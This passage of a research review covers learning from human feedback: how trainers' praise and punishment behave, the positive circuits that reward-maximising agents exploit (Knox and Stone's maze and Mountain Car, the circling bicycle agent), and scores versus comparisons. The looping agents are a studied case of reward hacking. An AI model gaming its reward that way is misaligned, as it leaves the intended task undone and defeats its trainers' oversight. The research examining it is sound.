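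The agent used two running totals to measure how often the trainer had recently given feedback. After each piece, it multiplied both totals by 0.2, added 1 to the first if the trainer had responded, and always added 1 to the second. The frequency was the first total divided by the second. If the trainer had responded to every piece for a while, the frequency was 1. It fell to 0.2 after one piece without feedback and to 0.04 after two, and a single response then raised it to about 0.8. The agent therefore reacted to a lapse of attention almost immediately. It chose at random among its best, second-best, upper-quartile, median and worst placements, and generally favoured worse ones when the frequency was low.

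Misbehaviour didn't significantly change how often the students gave feedback, but it did affect learning. When the researchers later tested all the agents without deliberate mistakes, the greedy agents cleared more lines than either of the other groups.

Knox and colleagues then looked only at successful trainers, whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines. They reasoned that a deliberately bad move looks like misbehaviour only if the agent normally plays well. This left 16 students with greedy agents and 10 in each of the other groups. In this subset, the reactive agents received the most feedback, but the difference from the greedy group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The researchers nevertheless say the experiment shows that misbehaviour can increase a teacher's attention.

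That conclusion is too strong. The researchers had assigned students to groups at random, but they chose this smaller sample by how well the agents performed. An agent that keeps making deliberate mistakes may need an unusually persistent trainer to succeed. If so, the successful trainers in the reactive group would have given more feedback whichever agent they trained.

More feedback might not have helped anyway. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves taught the agents to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which is little use to an agent trying to pick the best one. A linear model that fits the bad moves better may also fit the good ones worse. Or the students may have become frustrated and judged less carefully. To find out, the researchers proposed keeping the same moves but replacing the students' feedback with feedback from a fixed rule. If the misbehaving agents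 still learned less, the choice of moves would be the cause.

### The virtual dog

These studies show how much feedback trainers give, and of which kind, but show little about the standard trainers apply. A trainer who praises less over time might be judging the agent against its own past behaviour, or might just be tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore had people judge the same move by agents with different histories.

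They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on any green ones. The researchers told participants that because of earlier training, their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them an example of each:

- A bad dog walks straight through the green cells to the goal.
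- An alright dog moves left, then up and on to the goal. It avoids the green cells but takes longer than it needs to.
- A good dog takes the shortest route that avoids the green cells.

After every step, the participant set a slider that ran from −50 to 50. It started in the middle, at "do nothing", and had labels for different levels of praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock.

Each participant watched a dog make three trips from the same starting cell. The researchers had programmed every step, so the dogs did not learn. In the first two trips, each dog behaved according to its label. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that trip, when every dog made the same move from the same cell and only its history differed. Later steps would be less useful because participants would already have seen the dog's behavior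 change.

If people judge actions by a fixed standard, all three groups should give this step about the same feedback. If they judge improvement, the group that had just seen bad behaviour should praise it, but the groups that had seen alright or good behaviour should not.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
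| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People whose dog had been bad tended to praise the step, and the others tended to punish it. Feedback in the bad group differed significantly from feedback in both the alright and good groups (p < 0.01 for each). The alright and good groups did not differ significantly from each other.

This is good evidence against a fixed standard. TAMER's H(s, a) can represent only one average rating for a given step in a given cell, but here the average was positive or negative depending on what the dog had done before. Random mistakes of the kind Advise allows for would not reverse the typical response.

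The experiment is weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage. An alright dog that takes the alright route again is doing as well as usual, so its step has an advantage of 0 and should earn neutral feedback. A good dog that takes the same route is doing worse than usual, so it should earn the most negative feedback. Participants instead punished both dogs, and on average punished the alright dog slightly more. The difference between the two groups could be chance, but the feedback for the alright dog was significantly below zero.

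Several explanations are possible. People may combine two standards, punishing any departure from the best route and giving extra credit for improvement. Or they may have lost patience with a dog that took the long way three times, apparently ignoring all their feedback. A person who had just severely punished a dog for walking through the green cells might also find a harmless step to the left pleasant by comparison. In that last case, feedback would depend on the agent's behaviour without the trainer deliberately trying to measure improvement.

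The experiment also can't separate what people saw from what they had been told, because participants with a bad dog had read that it was bad before they saw it act. COACH's trainers get no such label and have to work out the agent's habits by watching it. The effect might be smaller for them, particularly if the agent changes a little after every key press and there is no clear moment when it improves.

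Participants in the same group also disagreed considerably. After bad behaviour, the mean feedback was far below the median, which suggests that some people punished the step heavily even though it was an improvement. An algorithm that assumed everyone rewards improvement would misinterpret their punishment. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report the size of each group.

Finally, the result concerns one step a dog took in one small task, where participants had to judge every move. It doesn't show whether people reward improvement when they can stay silent. It also doesn't show whether they praise larger improvements more, or praise a good action less as the dog adopts it, though COACH's designers argue that trainers do both.

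### Which assumptions survive

The view of feedback as reward fits the evidence least well. It requires feedback to refer to the past, follow one standard and increase as the agent improves. Sophie's trainers violated the first requirement, the dog's trainers the second and Cobot's users the third. Participants still managed to teach Sophie, though the game's own penalties helped.

TAMER works better with generous trainers, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the ranking of the actions the agent has tried, though the agent may be slow to try new ones. The dog experiment weakens TAMER's assumption that a single function H describes the trainer. This matters most for Deep TAMER, which keeps learning from old key presses.

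The positive bias is a problem for Advise because its formula uses one number, C, for the reliability of both praise and punishment. When a trainer praises too readily, punishment is stronger evidence than praise. Suppose a trainer presses the good key after 90% of right actions and 40% of wrong ones, and the bad key the rest of the time. A good press should multiply the odds that the action is right by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, while a bad press should divide them by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If half the actions are right, this trainer is correct 75% of the time, so a designer would set C to 0.75, and Advise would multiply or divide the odds by 3. After one press of each key, Advise would put the probability that the action is right at 50%, when it should be 27%. The tests of Advise used random errors, so they could not reveal this problem. SABL allows for a trainer who stays silent instead of punishing, but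 it also assumes that people misjudge right and wrong actions equally often.

The dog experiment supports the central assumption of only one of the four live methods, COACH. Even then, it supports the idea that feedback depends on the agent's behaviour, not that feedback matches the advantage in particular. Punishing the alright dog for staying the same wouldn't harm COACH, since it would push the agent to try something better. Constant praise is riskier because it cancels out only on average, and over a few dozen key presses it may make the agent more likely to repeat whatever it happened to try first.

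Guidance is a problem for all four, because each applies feedback to something the agent has already done. Trajectory comparisons avoid this problem because a person judging recordings has nothing to guide. They also avoid the effects of general leniency and shifting standards. But the participants in all these experiments gave scores, so the results don't show what mistakes people make when they compare trajectories.

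## What happens when an agent adds up human rewards over time?

Most trainers praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 27 people who had trained Tetris agents and 19 who had trained Mountain Car agents. Forty-five of the 46 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment. This imbalance does a TAMER agent little harm, but an agent that maximises total reward can often get more by prolonging the training.

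### How a loop becomes worth more than the goal

Suppose the trainer on the six-cell grid presses the good key for each step of the short route (right from Start, then right from M) and sends nothing for any other move.

1. The agent moves right from Start to M and earns 1.
2. At M it can enter Goal, which earns another 1 and ends the episode.
3. It can also move back to Start, which earns 0. From there it can move right again and earn another 1.

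The loop pays 1 every two moves for as long as the agent keeps going. Knox and Stone call such a loop, which brings net positive reward each time round, a positive circuit. Whether the agent prefers it to the goal depends on γ:

| γ | Value at M of entering Goal | Value at M of going round forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.75 |
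| 1 | 1 | No limit |

The agent turns back at M whenever γ is above about 0.62. The trainer made no mistakes by TAMER's standards, because with every press they correctly rated the move just before it.

Knox and Stone give a more general example. If a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, its value is

0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

If the route to the goal also earns 0.5 per step, the reward on arrival has to be more than 50, however far away the agent starts. If each key press is worth 1, the trainer would have to press the key more than fifty times as the agent arrives. At γ = 1 no finite reward is enough. This helps to explain why designers could add up human reward without much trouble when γ was low. Sophie's trainers gave about 0.3 per action on average, and receiving that forever is worth 1.2 at γ = 0.75 but 30 at γ = 0.99.

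Programmed rewards can cause the same problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave a bicycle-riding agent extra reward for making progress, and it rode in circles to collect more. In 1999 Ng and colleagues showed how a designer can add reward without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a fixed rating, Φ, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. With γ = 1, Φ(Start) = 0 and Φ(M) = 1, moving right from Start adds 1 and moving back subtracts 1, so the extra reward around the loop totals 0.

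A human trainer would have to be just as strict about punishing every step back. If the trainer on the six-cell grid punishes only half of the moves from M back to Start, the loop is still worth about 25 at γ = 0.99.

### Replaying the Mountain Car feedback

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, first tested the idea on feedback they already had. They froze the models learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers' feedback and used each as the reward for a new agent, which learned with a version of Sarsa(λ) that looked up to three steps ahead. They repeated this at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent played 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

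At γ = 1, the car never got to the top in time during the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, it failed every time with 18 of them. The same models had worked well for a myopic agent. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

Two details suggest that the cause was positive circuits rather than a failure to learn. With every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it was doing well by the measure it was maximizing. The agents at γ = 1 also drove well at first and then got worse, as they would if they had discovered the loops while learning.

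However, these people had been training a myopic agent, and they might have given different feedback to one that kept avoiding the goal. Knox and Stone therefore also needed trainers who could watch a far-sighted agent and respond to it.

### VI-TAMER and the trainers who turned negative

For the live experiment, Knox and Stone built an agent that plans with the trainer's feedback as it arrives. They called it VI-TAMER, after value iteration, a standard planning method. The TAMER part learns Ĥ(s, a), its prediction of the trainer's feedback, as before. The planning part knows where every move leads and keeps updating the value of every state:

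V(s) ← max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′). It works through all the states every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per move, so its behaviour reflects new feedback within a few moves. Because VI-TAMER comes close to maximising the sum of the trainer's rewards, Knox and Stone could attribute poor results to the objective rather than to slow learning. At γ = 0, VI-TAMER behaves as an ordinary TAMER agent.

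A simulated robot frog had to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route from the start took 19 moves. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk first steered the frog to the water three times and had a practice session. Each person then trained a new agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Trainers could send a stronger signal by pressing the reward or punishment key rapidly. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained.

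The success rate fell as γ rose. The group sizes and significance tests imply that all ten agents at γ = 0 reached the water five times, as did seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. The rate at γ = 0 differed significantly from the rates at 0.9 and 1, but not from the rate at 0.7.

After training, Knox and Stone searched the 42 learned reward models for loops and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of them (83.3%). Their summary of the same experiment gives 86.6%, and their *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives 66.7%, but two of their papers report the count of 35.

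Giving more punishment than reward didn't reliably prevent the problem, since half of the trainers who did so still created a positive circuit. The seven who created none had all given at least one and a half times as much punishment as reward.

#### The bias depends on the learner

At γ = 0, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, and at 0.7, five of eight did. At 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward. No one had reported this before because earlier studies hadn't asked people to train such far-sighted agents. Designers therefore can't assume that trainers will show a positive bias with every agent.

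One participant, whose agent used γ = 0.9, said that the robot barely responded to reward and that only the punishment key worked. This was a fair observation, because on the six-cell grid, more praise for moving right from Start raises the value of the loop, while punishment for going back lowers it. In every group, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than the agents that did.

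Trainers may have learned to punish more because it worked, or they may have kept the same standards and had more to punish, since an agent that goes in circles does more things wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the shift came too late or was too small for most trainers at γ = 1, even though they had a practice session with the same kind of agent.

A trainer could get a far-sighted agent to reach the goal by punishing everything it does, because doing so would end the punishment. Knox and Stone rejected this as a general method because it works only if every possible ending is a success. If a pit is nearer than the goal, the agent will do better to jump into it.

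### Sending the agent back to the start

The far-sighted agent avoids the goal because it stops receiving reward there. Knox and Stone removed this incentive by making the task continuing. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start, but the episode doesn't end and the agent keeps counting future reward. The trainer sees no difference, since each new episode also began at the start.

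On the six-cell grid, suppose entering Goal returns the agent to Start, and the trainer again gives 1 for each step of the short route. An agent that keeps taking the short route now earns 1 on every move, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. The old loop still earns only 1 every two moves. At M, the agent compares two options:

- Enter Goal: 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100
- Move back to Start: 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99

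Both moves lead to Start, so the only difference between them is the reward the trainer gives for finishing. The trainer's generosity also stops affecting the ranking of policies when γ is below 1, because adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises every policy's value by the same amount, c / (1 − γ). Trajectory comparisons leave such a constant undetermined, which would be harmless here too.

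Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this one change and 107 trainers. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times, the highest rate of any group, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The groups below γ = 1 did not differ significantly from one another, whereas in the first experiment success had fallen steeply as γ rose. Designers normally avoid γ = 1 in continuing tasks because totals that grow without limit can't be compared.

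For γ up to 0.9, the agents that did better had also received a higher ratio of reward to punishment, as one would expect. According to Knox and Stone, the agents at γ = 0.99 were the first to learn successfully from live human reward while looking far ahead.

#### Starting elsewhere and blocking the route

If a far-sighted agent does no better than a myopic one at the original task, its extra planning must help in some other way to be worthwhile. The main argument for treating feedback as reward was that the agent could learn where the goal is and work out its own route. Knox and Stone tested this on the agents that had reached the water five times.

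In the first test, each agent started from ten cells off the shortest route and had 100 steps to find the water. Agents trained with a higher γ tended to succeed more often, and 18 of the 19 at γ = 0.99 found the water from all ten cells. Some agents may have visited these cells more than others during training, so γ may not explain all of the difference.

In the second, harder test, the researchers blocked a cell just before the goal, so the agent had to take a detour. Nine of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 still found the water, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1 and none at lower values.

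This is the best evidence for the first view, since a myopic agent that had learned the route perfectly could not adapt when the route changed. But ten of the 19 far-sighted agents failed too. Many participants said they had rewarded the moves they would have made themselves. If a trainer rewards every correct step equally, the rewards identify a route but don't mark the water at the end as the goal. A far-sighted agent can use information about the goal only if the trainer supplies it.

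### When the agent can't plan everywhere

VI-TAMER updates every state, which is possible in a maze of 30 cells but not in most real tasks. Common algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa(λ) mainly update states close to the agent. Knox and Stone built another agent, aVI-TAMER, to test whether the continuing version would still work under this restriction. aVI-TAMER simulates sequences of up to 40 moves from its current position and updates only the states it reaches in those sequences.

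With γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze, the new agent did much worse. It took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. It was also significantly less likely to reach the water ten times within 450 steps.

Knox and Stone blame the positive bias again. Every state starts with a value of 0. Because most feedback is positive, the states the agent visits and updates soon rise above 0, while distant states stay at 0 and look worse. The agent therefore stays near states it already knows. Praise for moves near the water would lead it to the goal, but the trainer can't give that praise because the agent never gets there to make those moves.

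Giving unknown states a higher initial value would make the agent explore, but too high a value would make it explore everywhere, even places the trainer had told it to avoid. The agent would seem to ignore its trainer, and it would no longer learn with the speed that made human feedback attractive. Knox and Stone suggested an initial value of roughly the average reward but did not test this.

Making the task continuing rather than episodic had no clear effect on the restricted agent's overall success, but it may have helped the agent remember what it had learned. Among agents that managed a perfect run early on, 4 of 11 later relapsed in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version, but the difference was only marginally significant.

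The Mountain Car models gave a more favourable result. When Knox and Stone made that task continuing, the car did better at every γ of 0.3 or more, by about 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99, though its performance still fell as γ rose above 0.7. The frozen models came from complete drives to the top, so these agents already had feedback for states near the goal.

#### Adding a pit

A final maze experiment added a black pit closer to the start than the water. All agents used γ = 0.99, and VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best on every measure. Among agents whose episodes ended, the restricted agent did better than VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that the restricted agent planned too poorly to find the positive circuits, which suggests that better planning can make an agent less useful when it is pursuing the wrong objective.

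They concluded that designers of practical systems should use myopic agents for now and leave far-sighted ones to research. An agent that ignores future reward has no incentive to seek out positive circuits, which is another reason for TAMER to set γ = 0, besides the argument that trainers have already considered the future.

### Do people expect a learner to add up their rewards?

The maze shows that people's rewards often can't safely be added up, but it doesn't show what people intended by giving them. Psychologists have traditionally explained reward and punishment as reinforcement. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares this idea's place in psychology to gravity's in physics. On this account, a parent who gives a toddler a sticker for using the toilet expects the child to do it again to get more stickers. But the parent may instead mean the sticker as a message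 that using the toilet was right, and expect the child to want to do what is right.

Positive circuits can be used to test whether a person expects the learner to maximise reward or is using reward to send messages. Someone who expects maximisation should avoid creating these circuits, or remove them once the learner starts repeating them, but someone sending messages has no reason to worry about the total reward.

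#### The dog and the garden

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk to help train a school of 24 virtual dogs. Each dog had to follow a path into the house and keep out of the garden. Participants saw one dog make one move at a time, from every possible position, and responded on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

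The researchers then added up each person's responses around a six-step loop that follows the path, cuts back through the garden and ends where it began. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that maximised their rewards could go round the loop forever without entering the house.

To check whether participants thought dogs were too short-sighted to exploit this, Ho and colleagues asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to nothing, and 92% said yes. If each scolding is worth −0.5 and each round of praise +0.5, this preference requires a γ above about 0.79. Most participants therefore believed that dogs look far enough ahead for the loop to be tempting.

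People's responses fell into two main groups of 17, with five people left over:

- **Rating the action:** These people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, much as TAMER and Advise assume.
- **Rating the place:** These people rewarded a dog for being on the path even when it walked away from the house.

Only one of the 39 people gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog. Those who rated the dog's location made a positive circuit particularly easy, since the dog could earn praise by walking back and forth on the path. Making the task continuing might not fix this, because if every step on the path earns the same reward, pacing earns as much reward as finishing. Their feedback also doesn't fit the idea that feedback signals whether each move was correct, although Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were teaching "stay on the path" as an intermediate lesson.

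#### Training one dog for eight days

In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance so that it seemed to improve, and it behaved perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight it took the six-step loop. The average total for the loop was now +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

Rewards for correct moves shrank from day three onwards, which partly explains the smaller totals. Participants may have been weaning the dog off rewards. COACH assumes that praise fades as an action becomes habitual, and here it did, but it stayed positive while the dog was behaving perfectly, when the advantage of its usual actions would have been 0.

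COACH also needs trainers to know how well the agent currently behaves, and they seem able to judge this. Participants' ratings of the dog's ability after each day correlated with its programmed ability at 0.93 on average, and their ratings of its improvement correlated with its actual improvement at 0.85.

The dogs in these experiments never learned anything, and none went round the loop repeatedly. A person might expect a dog to maximise reward but miss the loophole, as the designers of the bicycle experiment did. The results show that people's rewards are unsuitable for a learner that adds them up, but are weaker evidence about what people expect a learner to do.

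#### Teaching agents that exploit the loop

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports three sets of experiments. The first two again used isolated moves and a dog programmed to improve. In the third, participants taught learning algorithms that responded to their feedback, so a teacher who saw the learner exploit a loop could change the rewards.

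Some of the algorithms maximised reward, either by trial and error or by planning with a model of the task. Another treated each reward as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wanted. Like Advise and SABL, it used Bayes' rule to favour target policies under which the teacher's past feedback would have been likely. A second reward for the same move gives this learner more evidence that the move is right, but it gains nothing by going back to repeat the move.

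Across the three sets, Ho and colleagues found that people had a strong bias towards using rewards to communicate. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) cites recent work in which people failed to teach both kinds of simple reward-maximising learner to stay on a trail across a three-by-three grid. These failures partly answer the objection about unnoticed loopholes, because a teacher who watches the learner misbehave has a chance to notice the loophole. But they don't prove that the teacher meant the rewards as messages, since some people may understand that the learner is maximising rewards and not know how to fix its behaviour. In the maze, most trainers at the highest discount factors did turn to punishment, so people can adapt to a reward-maximising learner to some extent.

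### What remains of the first view

Treating feedback as reward is still useful when the trainer gives information about the goal, the agent can plan across the whole task, and reaching the goal doesn't cut off future reward. Under these conditions, an agent can do things in the blocked maze that a myopic one can't. If any of these conditions fails, the designer has to keep γ low and loses most of that benefit.

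The algorithm can also get its rewards from a better source than live key presses. Christiano and colleagues trained far-sighted Atari agents using human comparisons of trajectories. Their results support planning with human judgments, but not treating each key press as a unit of reward.

Recent classifications separate these uses of feedback, which the word "shaping" can blur together. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reserves that word for methods that add a signal to the environmental reward but still judge the agent by the environmental reward alone. It distinguishes them from methods that replace the reward, methods that redistribute or relabel it, and methods that guide the agent without changing the reward. On these definitions, the first version of Sophie used additive shaping, because her trainers' rewards were added to the game's own. VI-TAMER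 replaces the reward, while Advise guides the choice of action.

Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers only shaping rewards that are added to an existing reward. It doesn't apply to an agent that learns only from a trainer, because that agent has no original reward.

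## Do scores or comparisons teach more reliably?

Comparisons cancel out a trainer's general leniency, but that doesn't mean people compare clips more accurately than they score them. Even if they do, comparing may take longer, and an agent may learn less from each answer. The evidence is easier to weigh if we separate how consistently people judge, how much information they convey per minute, and how well the resulting agent behaves. Researchers have often tested only one of these, and several did so without human participants.

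### Perfect scores against perfect comparisons

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had a program supply either the exact total reward of each clip or only which of two clips had the higher total. They used 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. With scores, the reward model learned by regression, minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the true total. Scores should have worked better, because the exact scores determine every comparison.

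On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. On Atari the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently ahead. Christiano and colleagues thought comparisons probably did better on the robot tasks because the size of the rewards varied so much there. Suppose one clip has a true total of 200 and two others have totals of 1 and 2. A model that predicts 190 for the first has a squared error of 100. If it predicts 1.5 for both others, their squared errors add up to only 0.5, although it has failed to rank them. Training therefore mainly corrects the prediction for the large total. With comparisons, a model that scores two clips equally gets the same penalty whether their true totals are 1 and 2 or 190 and 200.

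On Atari, the researchers removed the difficulty by clipping the rewards, so that the model effectively predicted only their sign. They couldn't do this for the robots, because the relative size of the rewards mattered there.

The test shows that regression on widely varying numbers is hard. A person scoring clips from 1 to 10 would produce a narrower range, so scores might be at less of a disadvantage. But the program's scores were also perfectly consistent, so the test did not cover inconsistency in people's scores, the researchers' main reason for preferring comparisons.

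### How consistently people judge

The most direct test with people comes from outside reinforcement learning. For *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to answer questions with numbers or to see the questions in pairs and say which had the larger answer. In one task, people either estimated the distance between two cities or said which of two pairs of cities was farther apart.

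To compare the two kinds of answers directly, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted a tie as half an error. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and image search results, had no correct answers, so "error" in those tasks means how often people disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
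|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing gave fewer errors than scoring in every task, though the gap ranged from 2 points to 29. People apparently don't compare two things by scoring each in their heads and checking which number is larger. If they did, asking for scores would give at least as much information as asking for comparisons, since anyone can sort a list of scores. People's estimates of the distances between cities put two pairs in the right order barely more often than a coin toss, but people who only had to say which pair was farther apart were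 right 83% of the time.

The seven tasks were mostly questions of fact about things that stay still. A person judging a robot has to remember a movement, and may care about several aspects of it at once. The task closest to judging behaviour was probably the taglines, which people rated for originality, clarity and relevance together. Comparing taglines instead of scoring them hardly helped.

#### Scoring the same robot twice

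Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, measured how consistently people rate the same behaviour. They showed 90 Mechanical Turk workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers labelled each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, but nobody told the workers. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

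Workers who used labels gave the same clip the same label 76.3% of the time. Workers who used scores repeated the exact score only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. The last figure is no longer significantly different from the one for labels.

Someone who chose scores at random, spread evenly over the scale, would come within two points of their earlier answer about 40% of the time, compared with a match half the time for someone who chose labels at random. Allowing for chance, the scores look about as consistent as the labels, unless people crowded their scores into one part of the scale, which would make accidental agreement more common.

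The workers' standards also moved. Between the two halves, the average score rose or fell by more than the researchers' cutoff for 41 of the 45 scorers, and the share of good labels did so for 33 of the 45 labellers. The change was statistically significant for 27 scorers and 15 labellers. Both halves used the same clips, so the robot hadn't improved. Of the 74 people whose ratings shifted past the cutoff, 48 became more generous, so standards don't always rise during a session the way they did for Skinner's dog.

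People disagreed with one another even more. After correction for the number of tests, the typical scorer's pattern of answers differed significantly from those of 84% of the other scorers, while the typical labeller's differed from those of 58% of the other labellers. This is a problem for anyone who pools several people's scores on the assumption that a 7 means the same thing from each of them.

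Yu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to compare clips, so their study can't show whether people would have been more consistent when making comparisons. Fewer options made answers more consistent only up to a point, since people given just two options still contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of the clips.

#### Giving the number a meaning

Scores may be inconsistent partly because nobody has told the person what a 6 means. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) compared scores for robot demonstrations with estimates of how far the robot had got with its task. When the robot failed, the average standard deviation across participants was 28.3 for scores and 15.6 for progress estimates. For imperfect demonstrations, the figures were 22.5 and 16.1. Progress estimates also varied less when the robot corrected a mistake or didn't notice it, but these differences narrowly missed statistical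 significance. The pattern did not hold for perfect demonstrations.

Scores reflected how clean the demonstration was and dropped sharply for a mistake that the robot later fixed, while progress estimates showed whether the robot had finished. If a trainer gives the same low number to a clumsy success and a failure, the agent can't distinguish the two outcomes from that number.

Another remedy is to show people their own earlier scores. In a small test, *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) showed users four trajectories they had already scored alongside each new one. Two had the predicted totals closest to the new trajectory's, and two followed the most similar paths. Users could revise the old scores and skip trajectories that were hard to score. About three hundred scores were enough to train a good policy for pressing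 a button. Scoring a new trajectory against four old ones is partly a comparison, so the method gains some of the consistency of comparisons while still collecting numbers.

### How much people convey in a minute

Shah's participants finished the comparison version faster in every task, and about 3.6 times as fast for spelling and distances. These times are for the whole task, and because the comparison version paired the questions, people may have had fewer answers to give. The time saved per answer could therefore be smaller.

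White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite with moving robots. Twenty people each spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between two clips, in random order. The clips lasted one or two seconds. People made 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. With a simulated running robot called Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

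The two findings are compatible. People can see at a glance which of two circles is larger, but to compare two clips they have to watch both, possibly more than once. The scoring tasks differed even more, since working out the distance between two cities in miles takes longer than pressing "good". Yu's workers, who watched one clip at a time, took about half an hour for the whole study whether they used two labels or eleven scores. The time therefore seems to depend more on what people have to look at and work out than on whether they answer with a number.

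Practice may also matter. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took an average of three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips of similar length, about as long as White's participants took to rate a single clip.

A fast answer provides little information if it is often wrong. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit if it is always right, about a third of a bit if it is wrong 17% of the time, and less than a hundredth of a bit if it is wrong 46% of the time. Those are the error rates for Shah's distance task. The numbers people typed in that task contained more than the order of two neighbouring answers, so this calculation understates how much information scores provide. The more important measure is how good an estimate one can build from many answers.

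#### Five people's answers put together

Shah and colleagues tested this on three of their tasks. They repeatedly drew five people who had given scores and five who had made comparisons, estimated the items' true values from each group's answers, and rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. For the comparisons, they assumed that a person compares two items' true values after adding random noise.

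| | Spelling | Distances | Piano notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, comparing | 0.358 | 0.168 | 0.444 |
| Squared error, scoring | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Agreement with the true order, comparing | 0.277 | 0.547 | 0.513 |
| Agreement with the true order, scoring | 0.129 | 0.085 | 0.304 |

Kendall's tau measures agreement here, and is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Comparisons recovered the order better than scores in all three tasks. For distances they also halved the squared error, even though a comparison doesn't include how much farther one city is than another. Scores had the lower squared error for spelling, but the difference of 0.008 is effectively a tie because the results varied by 0.1 to 0.2 from one draw to the next.

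In theory, the choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. If n answers have to cover d items, the expected squared error per item from scores is

d × σ_c² / n

where σ_c is the typical size of the mistakes people make when scoring. The error from comparisons has the same d/n in it, multiplied by the square of their own noise, σ_o, and by a factor that Shah and colleagues could only pin down to a range. Collecting more answers therefore helps both methods at the same rate and doesn't change which is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion, with a rule that depends only on the two noise levels and on how widely the items' true values can range.

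The range for that factor is too wide to settle many real cases. Even at its narrowest it runs from 0.0002 to 80, so comparisons are certain to do better only if scoring is at least about nine times as noisy as comparing, and scores are certain to do better only if scoring has less than a seventieth of the noise. Shah and colleagues offer more useful practical advice, which is to collect a few scores and comparisons on questions with known answers, measure the noise in each, and then choose.

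The choice of pairs also matters. When comparisons are spread evenly across all pairs, the bound on the squared error grows with the square of the number of items. It grows with the cube if the items fall into two halves, with many comparisons within each half but only one pair linking them. A robot's early and late behaviour can form two such halves if people only compare clips recorded at about the same time.

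#### A comparison with a slider

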